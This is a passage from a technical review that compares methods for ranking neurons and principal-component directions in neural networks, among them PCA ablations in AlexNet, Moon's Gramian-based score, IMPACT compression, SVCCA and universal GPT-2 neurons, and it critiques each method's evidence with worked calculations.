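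where $\bar h$ is the average activation vector, $v_k$ is the component and $t$ is the position along it. For each point they search for the image patches whose activation vectors lie closest to $h_t$. A patch is the part of an image that can affect the layer at one position, so it is small in early layers and large in later ones. Side by side, the patches form a strip in which some visual property should change gradually. Neurons get strips in the same way, with the neuron's own axis in place of $v_k$.

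Patches with the highest activation along $v_k$ could differ from one another in every other direction. Choosing patches close to $h_t$ favours those near average in the other directions, so the strip comes closer to isolating $v_k$.

The 2020 version used synthetic images instead. An optimiser adjusted each image until its activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the target vector. Dey and colleagues also tried spacing the points so that equal numbers of observed activations lay between them, but most activations are near zero, so the points bunched up there.

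### Forty-two components or 2,782 neurons

In fc1, AlexNet's first fully connected layer, Dey and colleagues needed 42 principal components to explain 80% of the activation variance, compared with the 2,782 highest-variance neurons out of 4,096.

In any network, the first $k$ principal components capture at least as much variance as any $k$ neurons, because they capture the most that $k$ orthogonal directions can, and $k$ neurons are $k$ orthogonal directions. The only finding is therefore the size of the gap, which shows that the neurons in fc1 are strongly correlated. If all 4,096 neurons had the same variance, it would take 3,277 of them to reach 80% of the total. Compared with that figure, the measured count shows that the variance is spread fairly evenly over the neurons. It would also be spread fairly evenly over randomly rotated axes, which might need a similar number, so the count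 doesn't show that neurons are a worse basis than an arbitrary one.

These figures also limit how much of a component its top-ranked neurons can make up. A neuron's variance is $\sum_k \lambda_k v_{jk}^2$, so its squared loading on one component is at most its own variance divided by the component's. The first 42 components each account for 1.9% of the variance on average, and the average neuron accounts for 0.024%. A component with a 1.9% share must therefore involve at least 78 neurons of average variance, and any ten of them make up at most 13% of its squared length. Neurons with higher variance could make up more, but a researcher who finds such a component interpretable still can't assume that its top ten neurons explain it.

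### What the ablations can show

Dey and colleagues also removed components and neurons cumulatively, starting with those of highest variance, and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons. They conclude that the top components strongly affect what the network does.

The comparison between removing components and removing neurons is uneven. Removing 42 components from fc1 removes 80% of the variance, but the 42 highest-variance neurons account for less than 39% of it, and probably much less. This bound follows from the published counts. The 1,315 lowest-variance neurons together account for more than 20% of the variance, so the highest-variance neuron among them accounts for at least 0.015%, as does every neuron ranked above it. Removing a component also changes every neuron with a nonzero loading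 on it, whereas removing a neuron leaves the rest of the layer unchanged.

A fairer test would compare accuracy after removing equal amounts of variance. Removing 80% of the variance in fc1 takes 42 components or 2,782 neurons. Removing the neurons could easily reduce accuracy more, because it leaves only 1,314 dimensions, while removing the components leaves 4,054, including low-variance ones that may matter as much as the last component did for the cloud base at Cardiff. In that case, removing components would still reduce accuracy more per vector, but less per unit of variance. The effect per vector matters to someone with time to study only 42 pictures, but it is weak evidence that the network relies on high-variance directions in particular, because any change of that size might reduce accuracy by a similar amount.

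A control with random changes would help separate the effect of a change's size from the effect of its direction. The random changes must be scaled as described earlier, because 42 random directions hold only about 1% of the variance on average. If they lowered accuracy as much as removing the components did, the size of the change would be enough to explain the damage.

Dey and colleagues present ablation curves for components and neurons, each in descending and ascending order of variance. They don't include random directions or compare components with neurons at equal variance removed. The second comparison would need no new experiment, because they already measured how much variance each number of vectors explains. One could look up how many components and how many neurons explain 80% of the variance, then compare the accuracies at those two points.

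The comparison also depends on how the neurons are chosen. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports experiments that ablated groups of neurons in AlexNet and three other image classifiers. Selectivity alone again predicted the damage poorly, but selectivity combined with average activity predicted it better. Choosing neurons by that combination, or by their effect on class scores, might narrow the gap between neurons and principal components.

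### Ordered and shuffled strips

To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 participants two versions of the strip for each component or neuron, one in the correct order and one shuffled. Participants had to pick the one with a coherent transition from left to right, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer of AlexNet. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

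This is a better test than asking people what a strip shows, because it has a right answer, so participants get no credit for inventing a theme. In 2020 the researchers interpreted the strips themselves and warned that they were more likely to notice a change they were already looking for. But the test covers only part of what people usually mean by interpretable, because someone could order a strip by brightness or clutter and still have no useful description of the component.

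The method of choosing patches may also give components an advantage. It uses the distance to a target point, which adds up differences in all directions, and in fc1 the average variance of the first 42 components is 66 times that of the top 2,782 neurons. Moving the target along a leading component therefore tends to change the distances much more than moving it along a neuron's axis, where neighbouring points may get nearly the same patches. That would make the neuron's strip hard to order even if the neuron responded to something simple. Comparing neurons with lower-ranked components of similar variance would show how much of the advantage comes from the difference in variance.

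Dey and colleagues also publish component strips for two ResNets and a vision transformer, but they compare components with neurons only in AlexNet. *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* provides related evidence from ResNet-50, a later image classifier. It applies PCA to the trained network and projects activations from earlier stages of training onto the same components. High-variance components were almost fully developed early in training. A neuron is a weighted sum of components, so its development can mix early and late ones. This suggests that components track how the network learned, although a high-variance direction may appear to settle sooner simply because it is large compared with the other changes. Projecting onto fixed components also doesn't show whether a second training run would produce the same ones.

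### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the right directions in a trained network, so neither ablation nor a user study can establish whether PCA has found them. For the 2020 version, Dey and colleagues therefore built an artificial layer in which they knew what varied. It had 28 Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade out towards their borders. These filters respond to edges in an image, and similar ones appear in the early layers of trained image networks and in the human visual system. The 28 filters differed in frequency (how fine the stripes are), angle, and phase (which side of the edge is dark). The researchers ran ImageNet images through the layer, applied several methods to the activations, and looked for each attribute in the resulting strips.

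PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, with either three or six components. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovered all three. It looks for directions, not necessarily orthogonal, whose scores are as statistically independent as possible. Non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding recovered none of the three.

Dey and colleagues then examined InceptionV1, a trained classifier. They used as ground truth a manual study by Olah and colleagues that had sorted the neurons in InceptionV1's early layers into families. They expected seven attributes based on those families: the same three for edges and four colour contrasts.

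| Layer | Components | Attributes expected | Found by PCA | Found by ICA | Missed by PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor filter bank | 3 or 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Angle |
| InceptionV1, first layer | 16 | 7 | 5 | 7 | Frequency, green/red contrast |
| InceptionV1, second layer | 16 | 7 | 6 | 7 | Green/red contrast |

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed angle in the Gabor experiment because its components must be orthogonal. They used scikit-learn's ICA routine, which first reduces the data to the leading principal components and then looks for new axes within that space. Three-component ICA therefore worked in the same three-dimensional space as three-component PCA. That space contained the information about angle, but PCA's axes did not line up with it. Leverage scores depend only on the space, so they would be identical for the two methods, but rankings by loadings on a single component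 would not be.

ICA is poorly suited to ranking because it cannot determine the variances of its components. Software conventionally scales them all to the same variance, so their order is arbitrary. PCA does order its components, but its axes were worse than ICA's in this test.

The evidence is limited because it comes from only one filter bank, and the researchers judged the strips themselves, knowing which attributes they hoped to find. With 16 strips per layer and seven expected attributes, a lenient judge could find a match by chance. Counting matches for random directions would have shown how often this happens. The expected attributes for InceptionV1 also came from people studying individual neurons, so many neurons, at least in these early layers, were interpretable enough to reveal those attributes.

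### Why random rotations make a layer harder to read

An older experiment appears to favour neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used images in which people had marked objects, parts, textures and colours. For each neuron, it took the image regions where the activation was in the top 0.5% of that neuron's observed values, and counted the neuron as a concept detector if those regions overlapped enough with the regions marked for one concept. It then rotated the layer's axes at random and repeated the count. Fewer of the new directions matched a concept, even though a rotation is reversible and so loses no information.

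The neuron axes are evidently more readable than arbitrary axes, even though both carry the same information about the layer. This is probably because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so training tends to align some features with individual neurons.

This is consistent with the AlexNet study, because principal components follow the correlations among neurons and random rotations do not. Components could be easier to interpret than neurons even if neurons are easier to interpret than random directions. Later work compares both neurons and components with a further alternative, sparse dictionaries.

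The two studies also sampled differently. Bau and colleagues counted detectors across the whole layer, while Dey and colleagues were interested in the most important units of each kind. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, of which 60 are readable and spread evenly through the variance ranking, while 20 of its first 30 components and 10 of the remaining 226 are readable. The top 30 units of each kind would then include 20 readable components and about 7 readable neurons, but the whole layer would have 30 readable components and 60 readable neurons.

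The measures also differ in how much of a direction's range they cover. A strip shows a component's whole range, including both ends, which can stand for opposite things. The top 0.5% of activations covers only the extreme of one end. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) criticises such high thresholds because a set of directions can look uninterpretable at the highest activations but be interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse. Some of the drop after rotation may therefore depend on the threshold.

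Two experiments would make the results easier to compare. One is to count concept detectors among a layer's principal components, its neurons, and random directions, at several thresholds. The other is to give participants ordered and shuffled strips from random directions. If those strips were as easy to order as the strips for neurons, the ordering test would be failing to detect whatever Bau and colleagues found in the neuron axes.

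## Scores that add the effect on the output

Principal components describe how activations vary, but the directions that vary most may not affect the rest of the network. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) reports a manual check of a middle layer, over five random seeds, that found about 14 principal components that appeared irrelevant to the network's later computation. A basis designed to leave out such directions contained only 3.

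Several methods therefore include the effect on the output in the score. Most of them no longer rank by loadings. Moon's importance score still does, but the output affects it less than its construction suggests.

### Moon's importance score

Moon starts from a single input. Around it, a smooth network is approximately linear, so two matrices of partial derivatives, called Jacobians, describe how small changes spread:

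$$\delta h \approx B\,\delta x, \qquad \delta y \approx C\,\delta h.$$

Here $h$ stacks the neurons of all hidden layers, $B$ holds the effect of each input on each neuron, and $C$ the effect of each neuron on each output. The method comes from control theory, where engineers use matrices called Gramians to simplify a system. As *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) explains, one Gramian measures how easily inputs excite the internal states, and the other how easily the outputs reveal them. For the linearised network these are $BB^\top$ and $C^\top C$. Moon multiplies them,

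$$M = BB^\top C^\top C,$$

and takes the eigenvectors of $M$ as modes and the square roots of its eigenvalues as singular values. The weighted loading score, applied to these modes, then ranks the neurons.

The first example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. At an input of 0.5, $B$ is (0.740, −0.238, 0.464, 0.073) and $C$ is (0, 0, 0.689, −0.438). The only mode is (0.815, −0.262, 0.511, 0.080), with a singular value of 0.288. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores are 0.191, 0.020, 0.075 and 0.002, so the first neuron of the first layer ranks highest. Moon considers this ranking consistent with both Gramians.

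In fact, the output weights have no influence on this order. With a single input, every column of $M$ is a multiple of $B$, and

$$MB = B\,(B^\top C^\top C B) = (CB)^2 B.$$

The mode is therefore $B$ divided by its length, 0.908. This is exactly the mode that Moon reports, with squared loadings of 0.66, 0.07, 0.26 and 0.01. The output weights affect the scores only through $CB = 0.288$, which multiplies every neuron's score equally. If the output depended on the last neuron alone, that neuron would still rank last, and its neighbour in the same layer would keep 26% of the squared loadings despite having no effect on the output.

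Moon also sets $C$ to zero for every hidden layer except the last, because earlier layers affect the output only indirectly. The top-ranked neuron is in one of these earlier layers, so its effect is counted as zero. The table includes the missing values of $C$, computed with the chain rule.

| Neuron | Change per unit of input | Squared loading | Total effect on output | Change times effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
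| Layer 1, first | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Layer 1, second | −0.24 | 0.07 | −0.37 | 0.09 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.44 | −0.03 |

The products in the last column add up to 0.29 within each layer, so they divide the output's sensitivity to the input among that layer's neurons. The first neuron of the second layer has the largest product, and computing the products doesn't require eigenvectors.

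With several inputs, the output has some influence on the modes. Each mode is proportional to $Bw$, where $w$ is a right singular vector of $CB$, the Jacobian from input to output. The output weights help determine the combination of inputs $w$, and the loadings show how strongly that combination moves each neuron.

Moon's second network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and two outputs. At the input (0.3, −0.2) its singular values are 0.198 and 0.003, so one mode dominates. The scores are 0.124, 0.002 and 0.018 in the first layer and 0.042, 0.009 and 0.006 in the second. The second neuron of the first layer scores lowest, although it is the third most sensitive of the six to the inputs overall, because the two parts of the selected input combination (about 0.75 of the first input minus 0.66 of the second) nearly cancel in it. The score still doesn't directly include a neuron's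 own effect on the output. In the last hidden layer, the third neuron ranks below the second, even though its squared effect is 0.172 and the second's is 0.082.

Moon then moves the input to (−2, −2), where many neurons are saturated, meaning that their nonlinearity is nearly flat. According to the paper, the leading singular value falls to 0.060 and the mode shifts towards less saturated neurons. But the printed figures don't follow from the printed weights. For the first layer, the paper gives squared sensitivities to the input of 0.110, 0.030 and 0.018, but the weights give 0.002, 0.001 and 0.016, and a leading singular value of about 0.03. The qualitative result still holds with the corrected values. The first neuron's squared loading on the leading mode falls from 0.62 to 0.05, while that of the third neuron in the same layer rises from 0.09 to 0.71.

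A ranking that changes this much between two inputs can't describe the network as a whole. One could average the scores over many inputs, but Moon tested only these two tiny networks and didn't ablate any neurons.

### Directions ranked by gradient and activation

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, keep the singular vectors of a layer's activations but replace their order. For a direction $u$, they multiply the activation along $u$ by the output's derivative along $u$ and average over the $N$ images:

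$$g(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (u^\top h_i)(u^\top \nabla_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the activation vector for image $i$ and $\nabla_i$ is the gradient of the output with respect to it. This resembles the last column of the table, with whole activations in place of small changes. It ranks directions, so a neuron's loading plays no part in the order.

An average of signed products can miss an important direction. If the output is a linear function of the activations, the gradient is constant, so $g(u)$ depends on the activations only through their mean. In the three-neuron layer with centred activations, $g(u)$ is therefore zero for every direction, including the difference between B and C, which determines the output.

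For classifiers, Graziani and colleagues compare the average for one class with the average for all other classes, in units of standard deviation. This should highlight directions that separate the classes. But their printed formula for this case multiplies activation by gradient for each neuron, then projects the result onto $u$. Reversing $u$ therefore reverses the sign of its score, whereas in $g(u)$ the two sign changes cancel. The signs of singular vectors are arbitrary, so ranking by the printed formula requires absolute values or a rule for choosing the sign.

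They applied the method mainly to a late layer of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, using a tenth of the training images. The top direction for police vans responded to tyres and police graphics, but also to dogs' chests. They therefore clustered the images that activated each direction most and replaced each direction with the mean activations of its clusters. This separated the dogs from the vans, although the new vectors were no longer orthogonal.

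Thirty people then looked at sets of five image fragments, four from one concept and one from another, and picked the odd one out 88% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The concepts were evidently coherent, but the study did not include the same test for neurons or random directions. In an automatic comparison with neurons, the top images for most singular vectors formed a single cluster, while those for many neurons formed at least two.

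The removal test uses loadings again. To remove a concept, Graziani and colleagues zeroed the weights linked to the largest entries of its vector, for example 204 of 2,048 for the lionfish class. That is a tenth, though the stated cut-off, the 80th percentile, would remove a fifth. The accuracies after removing the five most important concepts were as follows.

| Images | Intact network | Five concepts removed | Random weights removed |
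|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.920 | 0.785 | 0.89 |
| Validation | 0.762 | 0.676 | 0.734 |

This is fairly good evidence that high-loading channels matter more than random ones. It doesn't show that they matter more than equally active channels, because the random ones were probably less active.

A second test, which masked parts of the image, gives weaker evidence. Masking five concepts severely reduced accuracy in 962 of the 1,000 classes, but each mask covered a fifth of the image, so five masks could hide all of it.

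Re-ranking singular vectors can't find an important direction that lies between them. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, search over all directions instead. Their principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top h)(u^\top c)\big],$$

where $c$ describes the model's response to changes in the activations. If $c$ is the gradient, this is $g(u)$ again. The solution is the leading eigenvector of the symmetric part of $\mathbb{E}[hc^\top]$, so a low-variance direction can come first if the output depends on it strongly enough.

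The eigenvalues can also be negative, for directions that contribute negatively to the output. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) extends PRCA to preserve the margins between classes and modifies the objective so that it can't become negative. The paper calls this change crucial for finding the relevant structure. Both versions choose subspaces but don't rank neurons.

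### Channels ranked by correlation with the score

*PCACE* (Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman, 2021) combines PCA with an older algorithm called alternating conditional expectation (ACE) to rank the channels of image networks. Its PCA step only compresses the data, although the name suggests a ranking by principal components.

In their example with handwritten digits, a channel in the first layer produces a map of 26 by 26 values, or 676 variables. They record these for 500 images of each digit, and PCA reduces the number of variables. ACE then looks for a transformation $\theta$ of the class score $y$, and a transformation $\varphi_i$ of each remaining variable $x_i$, that minimise

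$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\theta(y) - \textstyle\sum_i \varphi_i(x_i)\big)^2\Big],$$

with the variance of $\theta(y)$ fixed at 1. The channel's rank depends on the resulting correlation. The loadings belong to positions within one channel's map, so they couldn't rank the channels anyway.

Such a flexible fit can find a correlation by chance. Even a linear regression with 100 unrelated variables, fitted to 500 images, explains about 20% of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. Repeating the procedure with the scores shuffled among the images would show how high an irrelevant channel can score.

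Casacuberta and colleagues also tested two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, with 300 images for each class they examined. The top channels mostly responded to edges or background objects. In the first layer of ResNet-18, the second-ranked channel for Egyptian cats highlighted whatever was next to the cat, and the last-ranked channel highlighted the cat itself.

The choice of images may explain this. Every image shows a cat, so a channel that responds equally to all cats can't account for differences in the cat score between images. It would rank low even if the network relied on it to recognise cats. Including images of other classes would test this explanation.

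They applied the method to a version of ResNet-18 trained to predict nitrogen dioxide levels from street photographs of London. They ranked its channels on 300 images from the most polluted tenth of locations. The second-ranked channel, number 45, was consistently active on trees, and the lowest-ranked channels were not. They conclude that the method found features that predict pollution.

Channel 45 is in the first convolutional layer, where each value in a standard ResNet-18 depends on a patch of only 7 by 7 pixels, so the channel must respond to a texture or colour that trees have. Ablating it would directly test whether the prediction also depends on the channel, but Casacuberta and colleagues report no ablations and leave pruning to future work.

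### Weighting neurons before the decomposition

Chowdhury, Asante and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, bring in the output before computing the components. They want to compress language models by replacing each weight matrix with two smaller ones, which keep the layer's activations only along a few directions. Ordinary PCA would choose the directions that reconstruct the activations best. IMPACT first multiplies the centred activation of each neuron $j$ by

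$$a_j = \sqrt{(1-\eta)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]}{\overline{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}} + \eta},$$

where $g_j$ is the derivative of the model's loss with respect to the neuron, the bar denotes an average over the layer's neurons, and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. It then applies PCA to the rescaled activations. With $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary PCA, and smaller values give more weight to the gradients.

This is an attractive alternative to standardising. With $\eta = 0$, it also removes arbitrary differences in scale between neurons, because multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant divides its gradient by the same constant. Unlike standardising, it doesn't scale up rarely active neurons unless the loss is sensitive to them.

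In the three-neuron layer, treating the output B minus C as the loss gives gradients of 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. With $\eta = 0$, neuron A correctly drops out despite its large variance. But the first component is still the sum of B and C, which has no effect on the output. Compressing the layer to this one direction would make the output constant.

The derivation shows where the method loses the necessary information. If compression changes neuron $j$ by $e_j$, the loss changes by approximately $\sum_j g_j e_j$. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the square of this sum with an upper bound,

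$$\Big(\sum_j g_j e_j\Big)^2 \le d \sum_j g_j^2 e_j^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of neurons. The bound makes the problem easy to solve, but it discards the signs of the gradients. It can't distinguish equal changes in B and C, which cancel in the output, from opposite changes, which add up.

IMPACT orders directions by eigenvalue and doesn't rank neurons by their loadings. One could compute a weighted loading score from its components, but with $\alpha = 2$ and all components included, the score would equal the neuron's variance multiplied by $a_j^2$, so, as with ordinary PCA, no decomposition would be necessary.

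The compression results support weighting by gradients, but less strongly than the headline result suggests. The most informative comparison is with AFM, an earlier method that reconstructs activations without gradient weights. Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a 2023 language model, on mathematics, compressed it with each method, and fine-tuned it again. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The uncompressed model, with 6.74 billion parameters, scored 66.4%.

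| IMPACT, billions of parameters | IMPACT, accuracy | AFM, billions of parameters | AFM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.11 | 65.3% | 3.62 | 62.8% |
| 2.40 | 64.5% | 2.66 | 62.6% |
| 1.67 | 62.9% | 1.90 | 61.5% |
| 1.19 | 60.2% | 1.30 | 57.8% |
| 0.75 | 52.8% | 0.83 | 49.7% |

IMPACT is smaller and more accurate in every row. The paper's largest claimed advantage, a model 55.4% smaller at equal accuracy, comes from the third row. AFM's accuracy barely changes between 1.90 and 3.62 billion parameters, so a difference of 1.4 percentage points in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in size. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.3 points, because the GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same 1.67-billion-parameter model is only 5.6% smaller than the best competitor at equal accuracy.

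Gradient weights alone ($\eta = 0$) were not reliably best either. In a separate test on GSM8K, they gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%, at the mildest compression. At the strongest compression, they gave 58.4%, compared with 61.2–62.9% for $\eta$ between 0.25 and 0.75. These results are also hard to interpret as ablations, because the compressed model can learn to compensate for the lost directions during the second round of fine-tuning.

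## Neurons and directions that recur across separately trained models

The rankings described so far come from a single trained network, so they may favour units that exist only because of that network's random initialization. An alternative is to train several networks on the same task and give the highest rank to neurons or directions that appear in all of them. The reasoning is that networks solving the same problem probably need some of the same internal variables.

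To find counterparts, researchers run the networks on the same inputs and look for units whose activations rise and fall together.

### SVCCA step by step

Matching single neurons fails when one network uses several neurons to represent what another represents with one. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) therefore matches directions instead. Its method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, starts with two centred activation tables, $X$ and $Y$, one per network, whose rows correspond to the same inputs.

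The first step is to take an SVD of each table and keep the leading principal components that together explain 99% of the variance. Let the columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$ be the left singular vectors of these components. Each column holds one component's scores over all the inputs, scaled to unit length.

The second step, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $U_X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $U_Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. One more SVD gives all the pairs at once:

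$$U_X^\top U_Y = \sum_i \rho_i\, a_i b_i^\top.$$

Pair $i$ consists of the sums $U_X a_i$ and $U_Y b_i$, whose correlation is $\rho_i$. Sorting the pairs by $\rho_i$ ranks the directions by how closely they recur.

Because the scores have unit length, a component with 0.1% of the variance counts as much in the second step as one with 50%. To show how CCA alone can mislead, Raghu and colleagues compare a layer of 50 dimensions with two layers of 200, both of which contain the same 50 directions. The other 150 are noise in one layer and useful in the other, but CCA gives both layers the same correlations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that CCA can't distinguish any two layers once both have at least as many independent neurons as there are inputs. Discarding low-variance components first reduces these problems, but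 it can also remove an important component, such as the one that best predicted the cloud base at Cardiff.

Raghu and colleagues trained a small image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In a layer of 512 neurons, keeping only the top 25 SVCCA directions left accuracy nearly unchanged. Keeping 25 random neurons or the 25 most active neurons gave lower accuracy. But they didn't compare SVCCA with the top 25 principal components of one network, so the experiment doesn't show that recurrence is a better criterion than variance. A network that has to separate only ten classes may also need few directions in its last layers.

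They also tested the neurons that were most important to the top directions. Even 100 of these neurons could not match the accuracy of the first 20 directions, which suggests that each direction involves at least five neurons on average. As with the AlexNet components, a short list of neurons represents a direction poorly.

### Four rankings of neurons in translation models

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ranked neurons by their recurrence across separately trained models. They trained 18 LSTM networks on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models per language. The other three were auto-encoders, which only reproduced their English input. The three models in each group learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences. The researchers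 ranked the 500 neurons in the top layer of each model's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence.

- **Maximum correlation** gives a neuron the highest absolute correlation that it reaches with any neuron in any other model.
- **Minimum correlation** finds the neuron's best match in each of the other models and takes the weakest of these matches.
- **Linear regression** predicts the neuron from all the neurons of another model at once and ranks it by the prediction error.
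- **SVCCA** ranks directions by their correlation between two models.

A neuron whose best matches in three other models have correlations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 would score 0.9 by maximum correlation and 0.3 by minimum correlation. Regression can also detect information spread over many of the other model's neurons.

Bau and colleagues then erased units by setting them to zero and measured the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a translation and a human reference. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU by 15–20 points with each of the three neuron rankings, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2–3. Erasing only the top five SVCCA directions lowered it by 15 points.

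The gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons is large, but it may exist only because the bottom-ranked neurons are less active. A comparison with random neurons of equal variance would show whether recurrence matters beyond this difference in activity. As in the AlexNet study, the effects of removing directions and removing neurons aren't directly comparable.

Many of the top units tracked simple properties of the input. In one English–Spanish model, position in the sentence explained at least 63% of the variance in eight of the ten neurons ranked highest by minimum correlation. The identity of the current word explained at least 55% of the variance in nine of the top ten SVCCA directions. Any model that reads the same sentences can learn these properties, regardless of how it uses them.

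A verb-tense neuron from an English–Arabic model is more informative. It had a correlation of 0.66 with a neuron in another English–Arabic model and 0.69, in absolute value, with one in a French model. Its best match in the auto-encoders had a correlation of only 0.33. The auto-encoders also processed English UN documents, so the text alone doesn't explain why the neuron recurred in the translation models. Repeating this comparison for every highly ranked neuron would show how many recur because of the task.

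When they tried to control translations, Bau and colleagues instead used a simple classifier to find the neurons that best predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word. They then changed those neurons' activations, using the average activations for the two values of the property, such as past and present. An attempt succeeded if the corresponding word in the new translation had the desired property.

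| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The best tense setting lowered BLEU by about 2 points. Larger changes could produce nonsense that still counted as a success, such as a singular word with the wrong meaning. The tense result is good evidence that a single neuron can have a specific effect, but it supports selecting neurons with the classifier rather than ranking them by recurrence.

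### Encoded information and used information

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) criticises the usual way of testing neuron rankings that come from classifiers. Researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts an attribute such as tense from a model's activations, and use it to rank the neurons. They then check how well the same probe predicts the attribute from the top-ranked neurons alone. High accuracy may come from a good probe rather than a good ranking. It also shows only that the neurons encode the attribute, not that the model uses it.

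Antverg and Belinkov separated the probe from the ranking in multilingual BERT, an early transformer language model, using 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. They compared three rankings:

- The linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe. It comes from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), which also proposes ranking neurons by their correlation across networks.
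- The Gaussian ranking adds one neuron at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed activations.
- The probe-free ranking sorts neurons by how much their average activation differs between the values of the attribute.

The linear and Gaussian probes were tested with all three rankings, the same rankings reversed, and a random ranking. In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking in the right order. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare rankings unless the probe stays the same.

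The first test of whether the model used the neurons set them to zero. This had little effect, and the results hardly differed between rankings. The second test shifted each neuron towards its average for another value of the attribute and counted how often the model predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons from the probe-free ranking changed the form of 37% of words, while setting 50 neurons from that ranking to zero changed none.

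The Gaussian ranking gave the best predictions from a few neurons but the worst results in these interventions. In the nine main comparisons (three attributes in each of three layers), the probe-free ranking had the highest success rate five times and the linear ranking four times. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the probe-free ranking tends to place neurons that the model uses near the top.

But the test favours the probe-free ranking, which starts with the neurons that the intervention changes most. The intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and the ranking orders neurons from the largest difference to the smallest. A fairer test would shift each ranking's neurons by the same total amount.

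Rankings by recurrence don't use probes, so the objection about probes doesn't apply to them. But several models can encode the same information without using it, so the distinction between encoding and use still matters.

### Few GPT-2 neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across separately trained transformers. They compared five GPT-2 models at each of two sizes, trained on the same data from different random initial weights, and recorded activations on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words).

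With tens of thousands of candidates, almost any neuron will correlate with something in another model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline. For neuron $i$ and each of the four other models $m$, they compute

$$\varrho_i = \frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with direction $j$ after a random, approximate rotation of that model's layers. If the models shared only subspaces, the two terms would be about equal. A large difference shows that the neuron itself has a counterpart.

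They call a neuron universal if its score exceeds 0.5, and acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.2% in GPT2-small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the baseline may grow with model size faster than the correlation between real neurons, which would lower the share in larger models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT2-small.

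The universal neurons were usually interpretable. Some responded to one letter of the alphabet, to a comma as the previous token, or to medical text. But Gurnee and colleagues interpreted neurons above the threshold without rating a matched group from below it. Universal neurons also tended to have large weights, so a ranking by weight norm might find many of the same ones.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed GPT2-small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% three quarters of the way through, and over 80% of them stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. Setting them to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the other neurons to zero reportedly changed very little. The second result is implausible if taken literally, because it would mean that GPT-2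 barely needs 94% of its neurons. The researchers may have zeroed far fewer of the other neurons, but the paper doesn't give the number, so the comparison is weak evidence that universal neurons matter more.

### Subspaces and sparse features

Subspaces recur more reliably than neurons. Kornblith and colleagues found that the first two principal components arranged the CIFAR-10 test images similarly in two networks with different random starts. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which can be written in terms of principal components:

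$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i^\top w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

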